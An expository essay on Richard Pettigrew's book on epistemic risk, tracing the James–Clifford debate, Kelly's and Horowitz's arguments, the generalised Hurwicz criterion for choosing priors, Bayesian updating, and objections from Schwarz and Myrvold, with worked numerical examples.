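# Richard Pettigrew on attitudes to risk in belief: Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality

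## Believing truth and avoiding error: the problem before the book, 1896–2017

Richard Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) argues that rationality leaves people a great deal of freedom in what they believe. On Pettigrew's view, two people can share all their evidence, hold very different degrees of belief, and both be rational, because rationality permits different attitudes to the risk of being wrong. Even one person with a settled attitude to that risk often has several rational options. Pettigrew took a doctorate in mathematical logic and has been Professor of Philosophy at the University of Bristol since 2014, according to Academia Europaea's *Richard Pettigrew*. The book's central idea is much older and comes from a quarrel between William James and W. K. Clifford.

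### James against Clifford

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician and philosopher William Kingdon Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship but lets it sail anyway. He then claimed that it is always wrong for anyone to believe something on insufficient evidence. Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralised version of evidentialism, which is roughly the view that evidence settles what a person ought to believe.

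The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied in 1896 with *The Will to Believe*, which pointed out that inquirers have two duties that are easy to mistake for one: "Believe truth! Shun error!" Someone who believed every proposition would believe all the truths and all the falsehoods, while someone who believed nothing would avoid error but never be right. Everyone else falls somewhere in between, and James thought that where they fall expresses "our passional life". Clifford's caution then looks like one temperament among others. James attributed it to a "private horror of becoming a dupe", which he admitted he shared, though he thought that worse things could happen to a person. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a single wound.

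James allowed passion to decide a question only where waiting itself means losing something, as with moral questions, religious faith, or whether to trust that another person likes you. In most scientific questions nobody has to decide right away, and there he recommended waiting for the evidence. Later philosophers have mostly kept the two commands and dropped the restriction.

### Credences, priors and permissivism

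James was thinking mainly of belief as something a person either has or lacks. Pettigrew writes about credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. The usual view is that rational credences obey the laws of probability, a norm called probabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who violates this norm by being more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number, although six is even.

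On the Bayesian account of learning, a person starts with a prior, the credences they hold before any evidence arrives. On learning E, their new credence in X (the posterior) should equal their old credence in X and E together, divided by their old credence in E. The posterior therefore depends on the prior. Suppose an urn contains either three blue balls and one orange, or three orange and one blue, and a ball drawn at random is blue. Someone whose prior credence that the urn was mostly blue was 0.5 moves to 0.75, while someone whose prior was 0.2 moves to about 0.43. Both have updated correctly, so if both priors were rational, it is hard to fault either posterior.

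The dispute is over whether both priors could be rational. Permissivism is the view that one body of evidence can allow more than one rational response. In the 2021 draft of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew gives the example of a six-year-old godson watching the 2020 US presidential election, who knows almost nothing except that Joe, Donald and Jo are running. The boy might give each candidate a credence of one third. Or he might first ask whether Joe wins or loses, give each answer a credence of one half, and split the half for losing between Donald and Jo. His evidence does not determine which way of dividing the possibilities is right.

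Permissivism is interpersonal if different people can rationally respond differently to the same evidence, and intrapersonal if a single person can rationally respond to it in more than one way. It is more radical the wider the range of responses it allows. For example, a view on which the election evidence allows any credence in a Biden win between 0.1 and 0.9 is much more radical than one that allows only credences between 0.75 and 0.77. Pettigrew defends a radical interpersonal version and a more moderate intrapersonal one, and holds that both apply to most bodies of evidence, including evidence that is neither sparse nor complicated.

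The argument is set within epistemic utility theory, which treats the question of what to believe as a decision problem. An ordinary decision problem has options, ways the world might be, and a utility for each option in each of those worlds. A decision rule sorts the options into rational and irrational. In epistemic utility theory, the options are beliefs or credences, and the utility is their value purely as representations of the world, which Pettigrew takes to be their accuracy. People don't actually choose their credences, but on this theory a credence is rational if it would be rational for someone who cared only about accuracy to choose it.

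James Joyce's 1998 argument for probabilism is the model for much of this work. One measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. Whether or not it rains, someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a total inaccuracy of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while someone with 0.5 in each has a total of 0.50. Joyce showed that credences which break the laws of probability are always less accurate than some alternative in every possible world, for a broad range of accuracy measures. They are therefore irrational by the rule that one should not choose an option when another is better in every possible world. Applying this rule requires no probabilities, which will matter when the question is how to choose a prior.

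### Kelly's argument for full belief

In "Evidence Can Be Permissive" (2014), Thomas Kelly turned James's remark into an argument for permissivism, though he did not fully endorse it. Pettigrew reconstructs the argument using an account of epistemic utility from Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. On this account, believing a truth or disbelieving a falsehood has utility R, believing a falsehood or disbelieving a truth has utility −W, and withholding judgement has utility 0, where R and W are both positive. For a person who cares more about avoiding error than about believing truth, W is larger than R.

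Now let r be the probability that the evidence gives to some proposition X, and assume there is exactly one such number. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

- believing X: rR − (1 − r)W
- disbelieving X: (1 − r)R − rW
- withholding judgement: 0

Believing does better than withholding when rR is greater than (1 − r)W. Collecting the terms in r gives r(R + W) > W, so the threshold for belief is

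r > W/(R + W).

By the same steps, disbelieving does better than withholding when r < R/(R + W). For a risk-averse person, there is a gap between the two thresholds, and they should withhold when their evidence falls within it. If R is greater than W, the gap closes and the person should believe whatever is more likely than not, no matter how large their appetite for risk.

An urn holds seven purple balls and three green ones, and someone is about to draw one at random. Two people have this evidence and agree that it makes the probability of purple 0.7. The first has W = 3 and R = 2, which gives a threshold of 3/5 = 0.6. The expected utility of believing that the ball will be purple is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, which is better than withholding. The second has W = 3 and R = 1, which gives a threshold of 3/4 = 0.75 and an expected utility for believing of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so this person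 should withhold.

That last point makes the argument strong. Kelly's argument works even if evidence always settles on one answer, whereas most permissivists say it is sometimes too thin or too tangled to do so. The argument does require that many ratios of W to R be rational, and it is unclear how many are. With W = 1,000 and R = 1, a person would believe nothing with a probability below about 0.999. James plainly thought such caution excessive, but Pettigrew is unsure whether James meant to call it irrational, and leaves the matter open at this stage.

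### Why the argument fails for credences

Kelly thought that the argument, if it succeeded at all, "works just as well in a framework that employs credences". Sophie Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* (2017), showed that it does not. In her example, two people agree that the evidence favours the Democrat in an election. The one who cares more about believing truth has credence 0.7 in a Democratic win, and the one who cares more about avoiding error has credence 0.6. On the standard ways of measuring accuracy, the difference in values cannot explain the difference in credence, even though this sounds like a Jamesian disagreement.

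The problem comes from a property of those measures. A scoring rule s gives the accuracy s(1, x) of having credence x in a truth and the accuracy s(0, x) of having credence x in a falsehood. It is strictly proper if it is continuous and if, for every probability p, the expected score

p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x)

is highest when x = p and lower for every other x. The quadratic score, with s(1, x) = −(1 − x)² and s(0, x) = −x², is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines:

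−p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x² = −x² + 2px − p

= −(x − p)² − p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on x, and the first is zero when x = p and negative otherwise. So if the evidence makes the probability of purple 0.7, the expected score is −0.21 for a credence of 0.7, −0.22 for a credence of 0.6 or 0.8, and −0.30 for certainty.

Other strictly proper rules penalise mistakes differently. Pettigrew mentions a logarithmic one on which credence 0 in a truth is infinitely bad, while credence 1 in a falsehood gets a penalty of only 1. The expected score is still highest at 0.7. A person's feelings about error can change the size of the penalties, but never which credence is best. Credences provide a separate option for each probability, whereas full belief had only three options to cover every possible state of the evidence, so something had to set the thresholds between them.

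Horowitz does not need to assume that evidence fixes a unique probability. All strictly proper rules also favour Bayesian updating, so if two people update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree, their priors must differ. She considers a case from Sarah Moss in which the choice of rule would matter. An evil scientist is about to change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and you may choose which. The quadratic score rates these equally, while the logarithmic score slightly favours 0.8. Horowitz replies that ordinary disagreements about elections don't restrict the options in this way, so the case preserves very little of what James's followers wanted.

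Giving up strict propriety instead would have a serious drawback, because some measures of accuracy would then give people reason to change their credences without new evidence. Suppose inaccuracy were simply distance from the truth, so that credence x in a truth scores −(1 − x) and credence x in a falsehood scores −x. At a probability of 0.7 the expected score is 0.4x − 0.7, which is highest at x = 1. Someone with credence 0.7 would therefore have reason to become certain. Horowitz cites Frank Arntzenius's observation that such a person should take a guess and stick to it, even knowing that more evidence will arrive within the hour.

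Pettigrew also accepts strict propriety, for a somewhat different reason. On Pettigrew's account, the ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and a person's credences are more accurate the closer they are to that ideal. Pettigrew sets conditions on measures of closeness, and the measures that meet them turn out to be strictly proper. The more familiar defence, that rational people should expect their own credences to be the most accurate, already assumes that they maximise expected accuracy. Pettigrew could not assume this because he wanted to use another decision rule for priors. Horowitz had made this point in a comment on the blog version of Pettigrew's *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, and Pettigrew conceded that the usual arguments would not work.

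### Pettigrew's two papers of 2016

If attitudes to risk cannot have their effect through the utilities, they might have it through the decision rule. Pettigrew had tried the second approach twice before the book, with opposite results.

Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* (2016), argued that a person with no evidence must adopt the uniform prior, which gives every possible world the same credence. Anyone who does otherwise risks more inaccuracy than necessary. In the godson's case, credences of one third each have a squared inaccuracy of about 0.67 whoever wins. Credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 do better if Joe wins, at 0.375, and worse if Joe loses, at 0.875. The rule behind the argument is minimax, as Boris Babic, who has a rival account of epistemic risk, notes: choose the option whose worst case is least bad. (Stated for accuracy instead of inaccuracy, the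 same rule is maximin.)

The argument therefore rests on maximin, a very cautious decision rule, and critics attacked it. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017), from a symposium on Pettigrew's work, discussed this reliance on maximin. Wayne Myrvold, in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017), objected that people who start from the uniform prior cannot learn from experience as they should. James's complaint against Clifford also seems to apply with full force to anyone who looks only at the worst case. Pettigrew later gave up the argument, and in the published book rationality still permits the uniform prior but no longer demands it.

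The other paper, *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2016), makes room for bolder temperaments. Here Pettigrew used a rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1, and score each option by

λ × (its badness in the best case) + (1 − λ) × (its badness in the worst case).

The best option is the one with the lowest total. Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one has a badness of 10 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home has a badness of 12 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The totals are 10 − 4λ for carrying it and 12 − 12λ for leaving it, so a person with λ above 1/4 should leave it at home. In the epistemic case, λ is the weight on believing truth and 1 − λ is the weight on avoiding error.

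Suppose someone has picked a number from 1 to 9 and you have no idea which. Pettigrew proves that, given a strictly proper measure of accuracy, you should have credence 1/9 in each number if λ is 1/9 or less. If λ is higher, you should choose one number, give it credence λ, and divide the rest equally among the others. For example, if λ is 0.6, your credence should be 0.6 in the number you choose and 0.05 in each of the others. You can choose any of the nine, so rational credences can differ between people with the same attitude to risk, as well as between people with different attitudes.

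In the same blog exchange, Horowitz said that favoring one hypothesis like this seemed to her enough to disqualify the rule. Pettigrew had some sympathy with the objection, but replied with James's explanation that the intuition comes from our own aversion to epistemic risk. On this view, Clifford's position is one end of a spectrum of attitudes to that risk, and James was right that Clifford had given no reason why everyone should adopt it. This is a fair reply to Clifford, but it does not show that the other end of the spectrum is rational.

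Another, more technical limitation is that the rule considers only the best and worst cases. The priors it allows therefore either are uniform or give one world the highest credence and all the others equal credence. The godson could not use it to arrive at credences of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. For the book, Pettigrew replaced it with a generalised Hurwicz criterion, which weights every case from best to worst.

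## The book's answer: attitudes to risk select the first credences, 2021–2022

Pettigrew uses a bet on a fair coin to show that an attitude to risk can enter through either the utilities or the decision rule. You pay £30 and receive £100 for heads and nothing for tails. The bet gains £20 on average, but you refuse it. Perhaps extra money matters less to you the more you have. If you own £40 and your utility is the logarithm of your wealth, accepting has an expected utility of ½ log 110 + ½ log 10, or about 3.50, while refusing has log 40, or about 3.69. Or perhaps every pound is worth the same to you, but your decision rule is cautious. Under maximin, for example, you refuse because the worst outcome of accepting is losing £30, while refusing loses nothing.

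The French economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that utilities alone cannot explain all of people's caution about risk. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a hundred-ticket lottery with 89 tickets for £1 million, ten for £5 million and one for nothing. In lotteries of the same size where the other tickets pay nothing, the same people often prefer ten tickets for £5 million to eleven for £1 million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes gives both choices the higher expected utility. In *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020), a blog post written while he was developing the book's argument, Pettigrew concludes that some rational caution has to be in the decision rule.

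Strict propriety prevents Pettigrew from representing attitudes to risk in the utilities of credences, so he puts them in the decision rule and applies that rule to the choice of a prior. A person choosing a prior has no evidence and no credences, so the rule must work without probabilities. As Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out in 2021, Pettigrew must therefore drop the assumption that evidence fixes a unique probability for each proposition, which he does without comment. If evidence did fix one, it is hard to see how any other credence could be rational. Someone who thinks that probabilities are fixed even when there is no evidence will therefore not accept the book's starting point.

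Pettigrew presents the decision rule in chapter 6 of the published book, its consequences for priors in chapter 7 and the account of updating in chapter 8. These correspond to chapters 4 to 6 of the 2021 draft.

### From the worst case to every case

Suppose there are two possible worlds and you know nothing about which is actual. Option A has utility 1 in one world and 1.01 in the other, while option B has 0.99 and 1,000. Maximin, which the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, selects A because its worst case is better by 0.01. Hurwicz's rule, which also gives weight to the best case, selects B if that weight is more than about 0.00001.

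A third world brings the problem back:

| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.01 | 1,000.01 |
| B | 0.99 | 999.99 | 1,000 |

A is better than B by 0.01 in both the worst case and the best case. Maximin therefore selects A, and so does Hurwicz's rule, whatever its weights. Neither rule depends on the middle case, where B is better by almost 1,000.

The generalised Hurwicz criterion (GHC) gives every case a weight. List an option's utilities from best to worst, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ, and choose Hurwicz weights λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ that are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The option's score is

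H = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

and a rational person chooses an option with the highest score. In the example, GHC chooses B if the middle weight is more than about 0.00001. Maximin is the special case that puts all the weight on the worst outcome, and Hurwicz's rule is the one that divides it between the best and the worst.

The formula looks like an expected utility, but the weights belong to positions in the ranking, not to worlds. A world can be the best case for one option and the worst for another, so its utility can get a different weight in each. Hurwicz took his weight to measure optimism. Pettigrew objects that optimism is an opinion about how the world is, and treats the weights as attitudes to risk. A risk-averse person puts more weight on the worse cases, a risk-inclined person puts more on the better ones, and a risk-neutral person weights them all equally.

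### The axioms behind the rule

Why this rule and not some other? Following John Milnor's *Games against Nature* (1954), Pettigrew states conditions on a person's preferences among options and proves that anyone who meets them must be following GHC with some set of weights. In words, the conditions are:

- Reflexivity and Transitivity: every option is at least as good as itself, and if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
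- Weak Dominance: an option that does at least as well as another in every world is at least as good, and one that does better in every world is better.
- Weak Mixture Continuity: if b is better than a and worse than c, some mixture of a and c is exactly as good as b.
- Weak Linearity: two equally good options remain so if you multiply all their utilities by the same positive number or add the same amount to each.
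- Weak Summation: if a is as good as a′ and b is as good as b′, then a + b is as good as a′ + b′.
- Permutation Indifference: rearranging an option's utilities among the worlds makes it neither better nor worse.

The continuity and summation conditions apply only to options that rank the worlds in the same order. Without this restriction they would rule out sensitivity to risk. For example, (0, 8) and (8, 0) are both risky, but their sum gives 8 in either world, so a cautious person may value the sum at more than the total of their separate values.

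Permutation Indifference is the condition that most distinguishes GHC from its rivals. Pettigrew regards it as the least controversial condition for someone with no evidence, although critics have since disputed it. Objective Bayesians, who think that rationality fixes a person's priors, have long used similar symmetry principles to argue for the uniform prior, because it is the only prior for which maximising expected utility satisfies the condition. Pettigrew replies that this argument assumes expected utility from the start. Although GHC's weights treat all worlds alike, it can still permit a person to choose a non-uniform prior.

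He adds Strong Dominance, the principle that a rational person prefers one option to another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. This makes every Hurwicz weight positive. If the second weight were 0, for instance, GHC would rate (1, 1, 0) no higher than (1, 0, 0).

These two conditions rule out another that looks just as reasonable. According to Coarse Grain Indifference, if two options don't distinguish between certain worlds, merging those worlds should not affect how the options compare. The godson might describe the election as a win for Joe, Jo or Donald, or just as a win or a loss for Joe, and it seems that this should not affect his choice between bets on Joe. But take any two utilities with u greater than v:

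1. By Permutation Indifference, (u, u, v) is as good as (v, u, u).
2. Merge the last two worlds. Then (v, u, u) becomes (v, u), and (u, v, v) becomes (u, v).
3. By Permutation Indifference again, (v, u) is as good as (u, v).
4. By Coarse Grain Indifference, (v, u, u) is therefore as good as (u, v, v).
5. By Transitivity, (u, u, v) is as good as (u, v, v).

Strong Dominance contradicts the last step, because (u, u, v) is better in the second world and equal in the others. Pettigrew acknowledges in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) that Johan Gustafsson independently found the same conflict.

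Pettigrew gives up Coarse Grain Indifference. He argues that a person who is sensitive to risk may reasonably treat (u, v, v) differently from (u, v), because the first has a middle case and the second does not. He also has a less neutral reason to drop the condition, since adding it to the others would bring back Hurwicz's original rule, which puts no weight on the middle cases. Without it, a person's weights for three worlds do not determine their weights for two. When Pettigrew later considers evidence that rules out a world, he finds no principled way to derive the new weights from the old ones.

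### Which priors the rule permits

We can apply GHC to priors by using accuracy as the utility. The uniform prior over three worlds, w1, w2 and w3, has a squared inaccuracy of 24/36 whichever world is actual. A prior with credences of 1/2 in w1, 1/3 in w2 and 1/6 in w3 has a squared inaccuracy of 14/36 in w1, 26/36 in w2 and 38/36 in w3, so it could be more or less accurate than the uniform prior.

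For someone with Hurwicz weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on the best, middle and worst cases, the uneven prior has a weighted inaccuracy of

(1/2 × 14 + 1/3 × 26 + 1/6 × 38)/36 = 22/36,

which beats the uniform prior. With the weights reversed, the total is 30/36 and the uniform prior wins.

To find the best prior of all, consider only those that give w1 the most credence and w3 the least. Such a prior is most accurate in w1 and least accurate in w3, so its score is

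λ₁ × (accuracy in w1) + λ₂ × (accuracy in w2) + λ₃ × (accuracy in w3).

This has the form of an expected accuracy, with the Hurwicz weights in place of probabilities. By strict propriety, it is highest when the credences equal the weights, provided the weights also run from largest to smallest. If they don't, the best prior is the closest one in that order. Pettigrew's *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020) credits Catrin Campbell-Moore with helping him see that every strictly proper scoring rule gives the same answer. Rearranging a prior's credences among the worlds changes which world is its best case but not how good that case is, so GHC also permits every rearrangement of the best prior.

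| Weights (best, middle, worst) | Best prior, largest credence first | Priors permitted |
|---|---|---|
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) | 3 |
| (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 3 |
| (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 6 |

GHC requires the uniform prior if the weights are equal or rise towards the worst case. More generally, with three worlds, it requires this prior whenever the best case has a weight of at most 1/3 and the best and middle cases together have at most 2/3. Someone only slightly risk-averse in choosing priors would therefore start with the same credences as Clifford, whose caution is extreme.

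A general theorem covers any finite number of worlds. Divide the list of weights, from best case to worst, into consecutive blocks so that no block has a higher average than the one before it. Within each block, the average of the first few weights must never exceed the average of the whole block. Then replace each weight with the average of its block. The result is a permitted prior, and the others are its rearrangements. For example, the weights

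(2/10, 3/10 | 1/10, 1/10, 3/10)

divide into two blocks with averages 1/4 and 1/6. The prior is therefore (1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which has ten distinct arrangements.

### How much freedom this leaves

Every prior that obeys the laws of probability has a set of weights that permits it, namely the prior's own credences in descending order. If rationality allowed every set of weights, interpersonal permissivism would be as radical as those laws allow. Strong Dominance narrows it slightly by requiring every weight to be positive, which means that every possible world must get some credence at the start.

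Intrapersonal permissivism holds for some people and not others. Someone whose weights require the uniform prior has only one option, while a risk-inclined person with three different weights in descending order has six. Pettigrew calls this version of permissivism moderate, but even a few permitted priors can differ widely. With weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, a person may give the same world a credence of 0.90 or 0.04, and their attitude to risk favours neither.

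The argument requires that some risk-inclined weights be rational, since otherwise everyone would have to adopt the uniform prior. Pettigrew supports this with an example of an ordinary choice. Someone with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 prefers a gamble with utilities of (4, 1, 0) to a certain 2, because the gamble scores about 2.33. This is adventurous, but it would be odd to call it irrational. He thinks there are probably limits. Someone whose weight on the best case is above 0.999998 will prefer a gamble that yields 1,000,000 in one world and nothing in the other two to a certain 999,998. Ruling out such weights would also rule out priors that are almost certain of one world. Pettigrew is confident that some attitudes are too extreme, but he leaves the limit open because he knows of no argument that shows where it is.

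Limiting how cautious a rational person may be would not change the priors. A person who puts a weight above 0.999999 on the worst case prefers a guaranteed utility of 1 to a gamble with utilities of (1,000,000, 1,000,000, 0). Even if that preference is irrational, much smaller weights also lead to the uniform prior.

### Why the rule applies only once

Using GHC repeatedly can leave a person worse off in every world than they could have been. Suppose you have to choose between (0, 8) and (3, 3), and then between (8, 0) and (3, 3). If your weight on the best case is below 3/8, each risky option scores less than 3, so you take the safe one both times and end up with (6, 6). Taking both risks would have given you (8, 8). If the safe option is (5, 5) instead, a risk-inclined person with a weight of 3/4 on the best case takes both risks and ends up with (8, 8) when they could have had (10, 10).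 Pettigrew proves that some such series of choices exists for every set of unequal weights.

The same thing can happen within a single prior. With two worlds and weights of 3/4 and 1/4, GHC permits the priors (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4). But if you chose your credence in each world separately, GHC would also permit 1/4 in both. Those credences sum to only 1/2, so by Joyce's result some other pair of credences is more accurate in both worlds.

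One solution would be to apply Weak Summation to all options, including those that rank the worlds differently. Only equal weights would then be allowed, and everyone would have to start with the uniform prior. Pettigrew instead applies GHC only once, to the choice of a whole prior at the beginning of a person's epistemic life. He acknowledges that he does this to keep permissivism about risk, and remarks that for a theory of this kind "inconsistency or impermissivism always threatens". The restriction has some independent support, because GHC is a rule for people without probabilities, and anyone who has chosen a prior already has them.

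### From priors to posteriors

Using GHC again when evidence arrives, with the same weights and the same options, would permit the same credences as before, including positive credence in worlds that the evidence has ruled out. Limiting the options to credences that assign 1 to the evidence excludes those worlds, but the result can still conflict with Bayes' rule. For example, if your weights are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), your prior is (5/12, 1/6, 5/12), and you learn that w3 is not actual, GHC would require a credence of 1/2 in each remaining world, whereas Bayes' rule gives 5/7 and 2/7.

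One could also choose a prior and a plan for updating it together. R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew had shown that if your plan departs from Bayes' rule, some other prior and plan have greater total accuracy in every world. In *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020), Pettigrew used this result to justify updating but applied GHC only to the prior. Applying GHC to the prior and plan together makes the right prior depend on what you might later learn, and people rarely know in advance what evidence they will get. With weights of (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), you should start with the uniform prior if you will learn which world is actual. If you will learn only whether it is w3, and you measure accuracy with the quadratic score, the best prior is about (0.33, 0.43, 0.24).

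The book uses an argument from Dmitri Gallow's *Learning and Value Change* (2019) instead. On Gallow's account, learning E changes what you value: you stop caring how accurate your credences would be in worlds where E is false. In those worlds every possible posterior gets the same fixed value, k, and elsewhere its value is still its accuracy. You then use your prior P to choose the posterior Q with the highest expected value:

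(sum over worlds w in E of P(w) × accuracy of Q in w) + k × P(not-E).

The last term is the same for every Q, so it cannot affect the choice. We can also divide the rest by P(E) without affecting the choice, which turns each P(w) into P(w given E). The result is the expected accuracy of Q according to the prior conditional on E. By strict propriety, it is highest when Q is that conditional probability, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

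Suppose someone's weights and prior are both (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and they learn that w3 is not actual. The remaining credences are 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 5/6, so the posterior is 3/5 in w1 and 2/5 in w2. The same person could have started with the reverse prior, (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). The remaining credences would be 1/6 and 1/3, and the posterior would be 1/3 in w1 and 2/3 in w2. So a person with the same attitude to risk and the same evidence may rationally think either world more likely. Different priors usually lead to different posteriors unless the evidence is conclusive, which is why Pettigrew thinks permissivism holds for most bodies of evidence.

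Horowitz had asked why anyone should use one rule to choose priors and another to choose posteriors, and why they should use these two rules in particular. Pettigrew answers the first question by arguing that having credences makes new rules available. To answer the second, he builds on work by Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran to argue that people with credences should maximise expected utility. One of his premises, Trade-Off Indifference, is that if two worlds are equally likely, a gain in one exactly makes up for an equal loss in the other. So (0, 8) must be exactly as good as (4, 4) for a person with equal credences in the two worlds.

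That premise rules out aversion to risk. In the 2020 post on posteriors, Pettigrew had instead concluded that someone who chose priors with a risk-sensitive rule would naturally keep using one. By the 2021 draft, he denies that requiring neutrality at this stage goes against James's permissiveness. The best argument for this is that the prior already reflects the person's attitude to risk, so a second risk-sensitive rule would count it twice. That is plausible for credences, but it is harder to reconcile with the Allais choices, where people know the probabilities and Pettigrew still thinks they can rationally be cautious.

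## Objections to the book and the replies, 2021–2025

### Learning from experience

On Pettigrew's account, a person forms all their later credences by updating their prior with Bayes' rule, so the prior determines what they can learn from experience. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* (2021), thinks this leads to the biggest flaw in the theory. Suppose you are on an island and the first 17 birds you see are green. You should be fairly confident that the next one will be green too, although your evidence is also compatible with its being another color. Since Bayes' rule only rescales your credences in the worlds your evidence leaves open, you can have this confidence only if your prior gave more credence to worlds where the pattern continues than to worlds where it breaks.

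A risk-averse person cannot have a prior that supports induction, because GHC requires them to start with the uniform one. If birds come in five colours, their credence that the next bird is green will still be 1/5 after they have seen 17 green birds. A risk-inclined person can have a suitable prior, but GHC also permits every rearrangement of its credences. It would be just as rational for them to start with a prior on which seeing 17 green birds makes it very likely that the next is blue. In another of Schwarz's examples, GHC permits a prior on which the ordinary experience of walking in the rain makes it likely that Russia has invaded Mongolia.

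Pettigrew discusses a simpler version of the problem, which Myrvold had raised against his earlier work. An urn contains four balls, either one green and three purple or three green and one purple. You draw a ball, put it back and draw again. With two hypotheses about the urn and four possible results, there are eight worlds.

The uniform prior gives each world a credence of 1/8. If the first ball is green, four worlds remain, with a credence of 1/4 each. The second ball is green in two of them, so your credence that it will be green is 1/2, as it was before you drew anything. Your credence that the urn is mostly green also stays at 1/2.

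To learn from the draw, you need credences that match the chances. If there is one green ball in four, for instance, your credence in green should be 1/4. This norm is the Principal Principle. Together with equal credence in the two hypotheses, it gives the following prior:

| | Green, green | Green, purple | Purple, green | Purple, purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One green ball | 1/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 9/32 |
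| Three green balls | 9/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 |

After a green ball, the two left-hand columns remain, and their credences sum to 16/32. Your credence that the urn is mostly green rises to 12/16, or 3/4, and your credence that the next ball will be green rises to 10/16, or 5/8.

GHC permits this prior, but only for someone who puts 9/16 of their Hurwicz weight on the best two of the eight cases. A risk-neutral person puts 1/4 there. If the urn instead had either one green ball in eight or seven in eight, the required weight would be 49/64. In general, a person must be more risk-inclined to learn from a single draw when the draw is more informative.

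Pettigrew considers two repairs. One is to rule out any Hurwicz weights that do not permit a prior obeying the Principal Principle. There is a good accuracy argument for obeying the principle, because whichever hypothesis about the urn is true, the prior in the table has a lower expected inaccuracy, calculated from the chances, than the uniform prior (about 0.80 against 0.875, with the squared measure applied to the eight worlds). But the weights this requires depend on which chances are possible, and Pettigrew does not think a rational attitude to risk has to vary with the contents of urns.

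The other repair changes the rule. A person works out how accurate a prior would be on average under each hypothesis about the chances, then ranks these averages, rather than worlds, from best to worst and applies their weights to the ranking. Every prior this rule selects obeys the Principal Principle. In the urn case, even a very cautious person would give each hypothesis a credence of 1/2 and move to 5/8 after seeing a green ball.

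Pettigrew ends up requiring neither repair. He thinks it is also reasonable to care about how accurate your prior will actually be, and to be cautious about that, so a person may use either rule. This means someone can be rational and still learn nothing about the urn from the first draw. In the published book, Pettigrew still accepts this, "however little we like the consequences", but points out that his theory no longer requires such priors. That only partly answers Myrvold's original complaint, since GHC still requires cautious people to have the uniform prior.

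Schwarz finds both repairs inadequate. Restricting the weights would hardly help, because weights that permit a sensible prior also permit its rearrangements. There are 420 ways to arrange the eight credences in the table, and only one matches the chances. If you swap the two rows, for example, a green ball makes you 3/4 confident that the urn is mostly purple. Changing the rule works better, but people also learn where there are no well-defined chances, as with the birds. Even for the urn, the change works only if you consider only the two hypotheses. If you also consider chances that vary from one draw to the next, you can obey the Principal Principle and still treat a green ball as strong evidence of a mostly purple urn.

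The trouble comes from Permutation Indifference, the axiom that treats all worlds alike. For every permitted prior on which drawing green is evidence for a mostly green urn, the axiom permits another on which it is equally strong evidence against one. This is true whatever Hurwicz weights are chosen. Pettigrew thinks that without evidence nothing could justify treating the worlds differently. Schwarz calls the axiom "insane", because a rational person should give less weight to sceptical scenarios even when no evidence rules them out. On this view, epistemic utility theory can explain the structural demand that credences fit together, but not rationality's substantive demands, such as treating green birds as a sign of more green birds.

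This is the most damaging objection critics have raised. Schwarz needs to show only that some worlds deserve more credence than others from the start, not that there is a single rational prior. Many priors could meet that condition, so permissivism might survive in a narrower form. But Pettigrew's argument for permissivism would fail, because it relies on GHC, which depends on the axiom.

### Switching credences without new evidence

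If several priors are rational for the same person, it is unclear why they should keep the one they have. For someone with no evidence and Hurwicz weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, GHC permits three priors, each of which gives 5/12 to two of the three worlds and 2/12 to the other. Adopting all three in quick succession looks irrational, although each prior is rational in itself. Pettigrew calls this "brute shuffling", a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

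He replies that it depends on whether the person still relies on their old credences. If they do, strict propriety counts against the switch. Expected squared inaccuracy, calculated with the prior (5/12, 5/12, 2/12), is 0.625 for keeping that prior and 0.75 for switching to (5/12, 2/12, 5/12). But people can also stop relying on their credences altogether. They can then start again, using GHC to choose a new prior and updating it on all their evidence. Pettigrew calls the decision to start again arational, because the person gives up the perspective from which they could judge it.

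He thinks people rarely do this. It may take a psychological crisis, or the realisation that their outlook is an accident of upbringing. Replacing credences about thousands or millions of possibilities would also be hard work. So when we hear about the shuffler, we assume they still rely on their old credences, and we judge them irrational for that reason.

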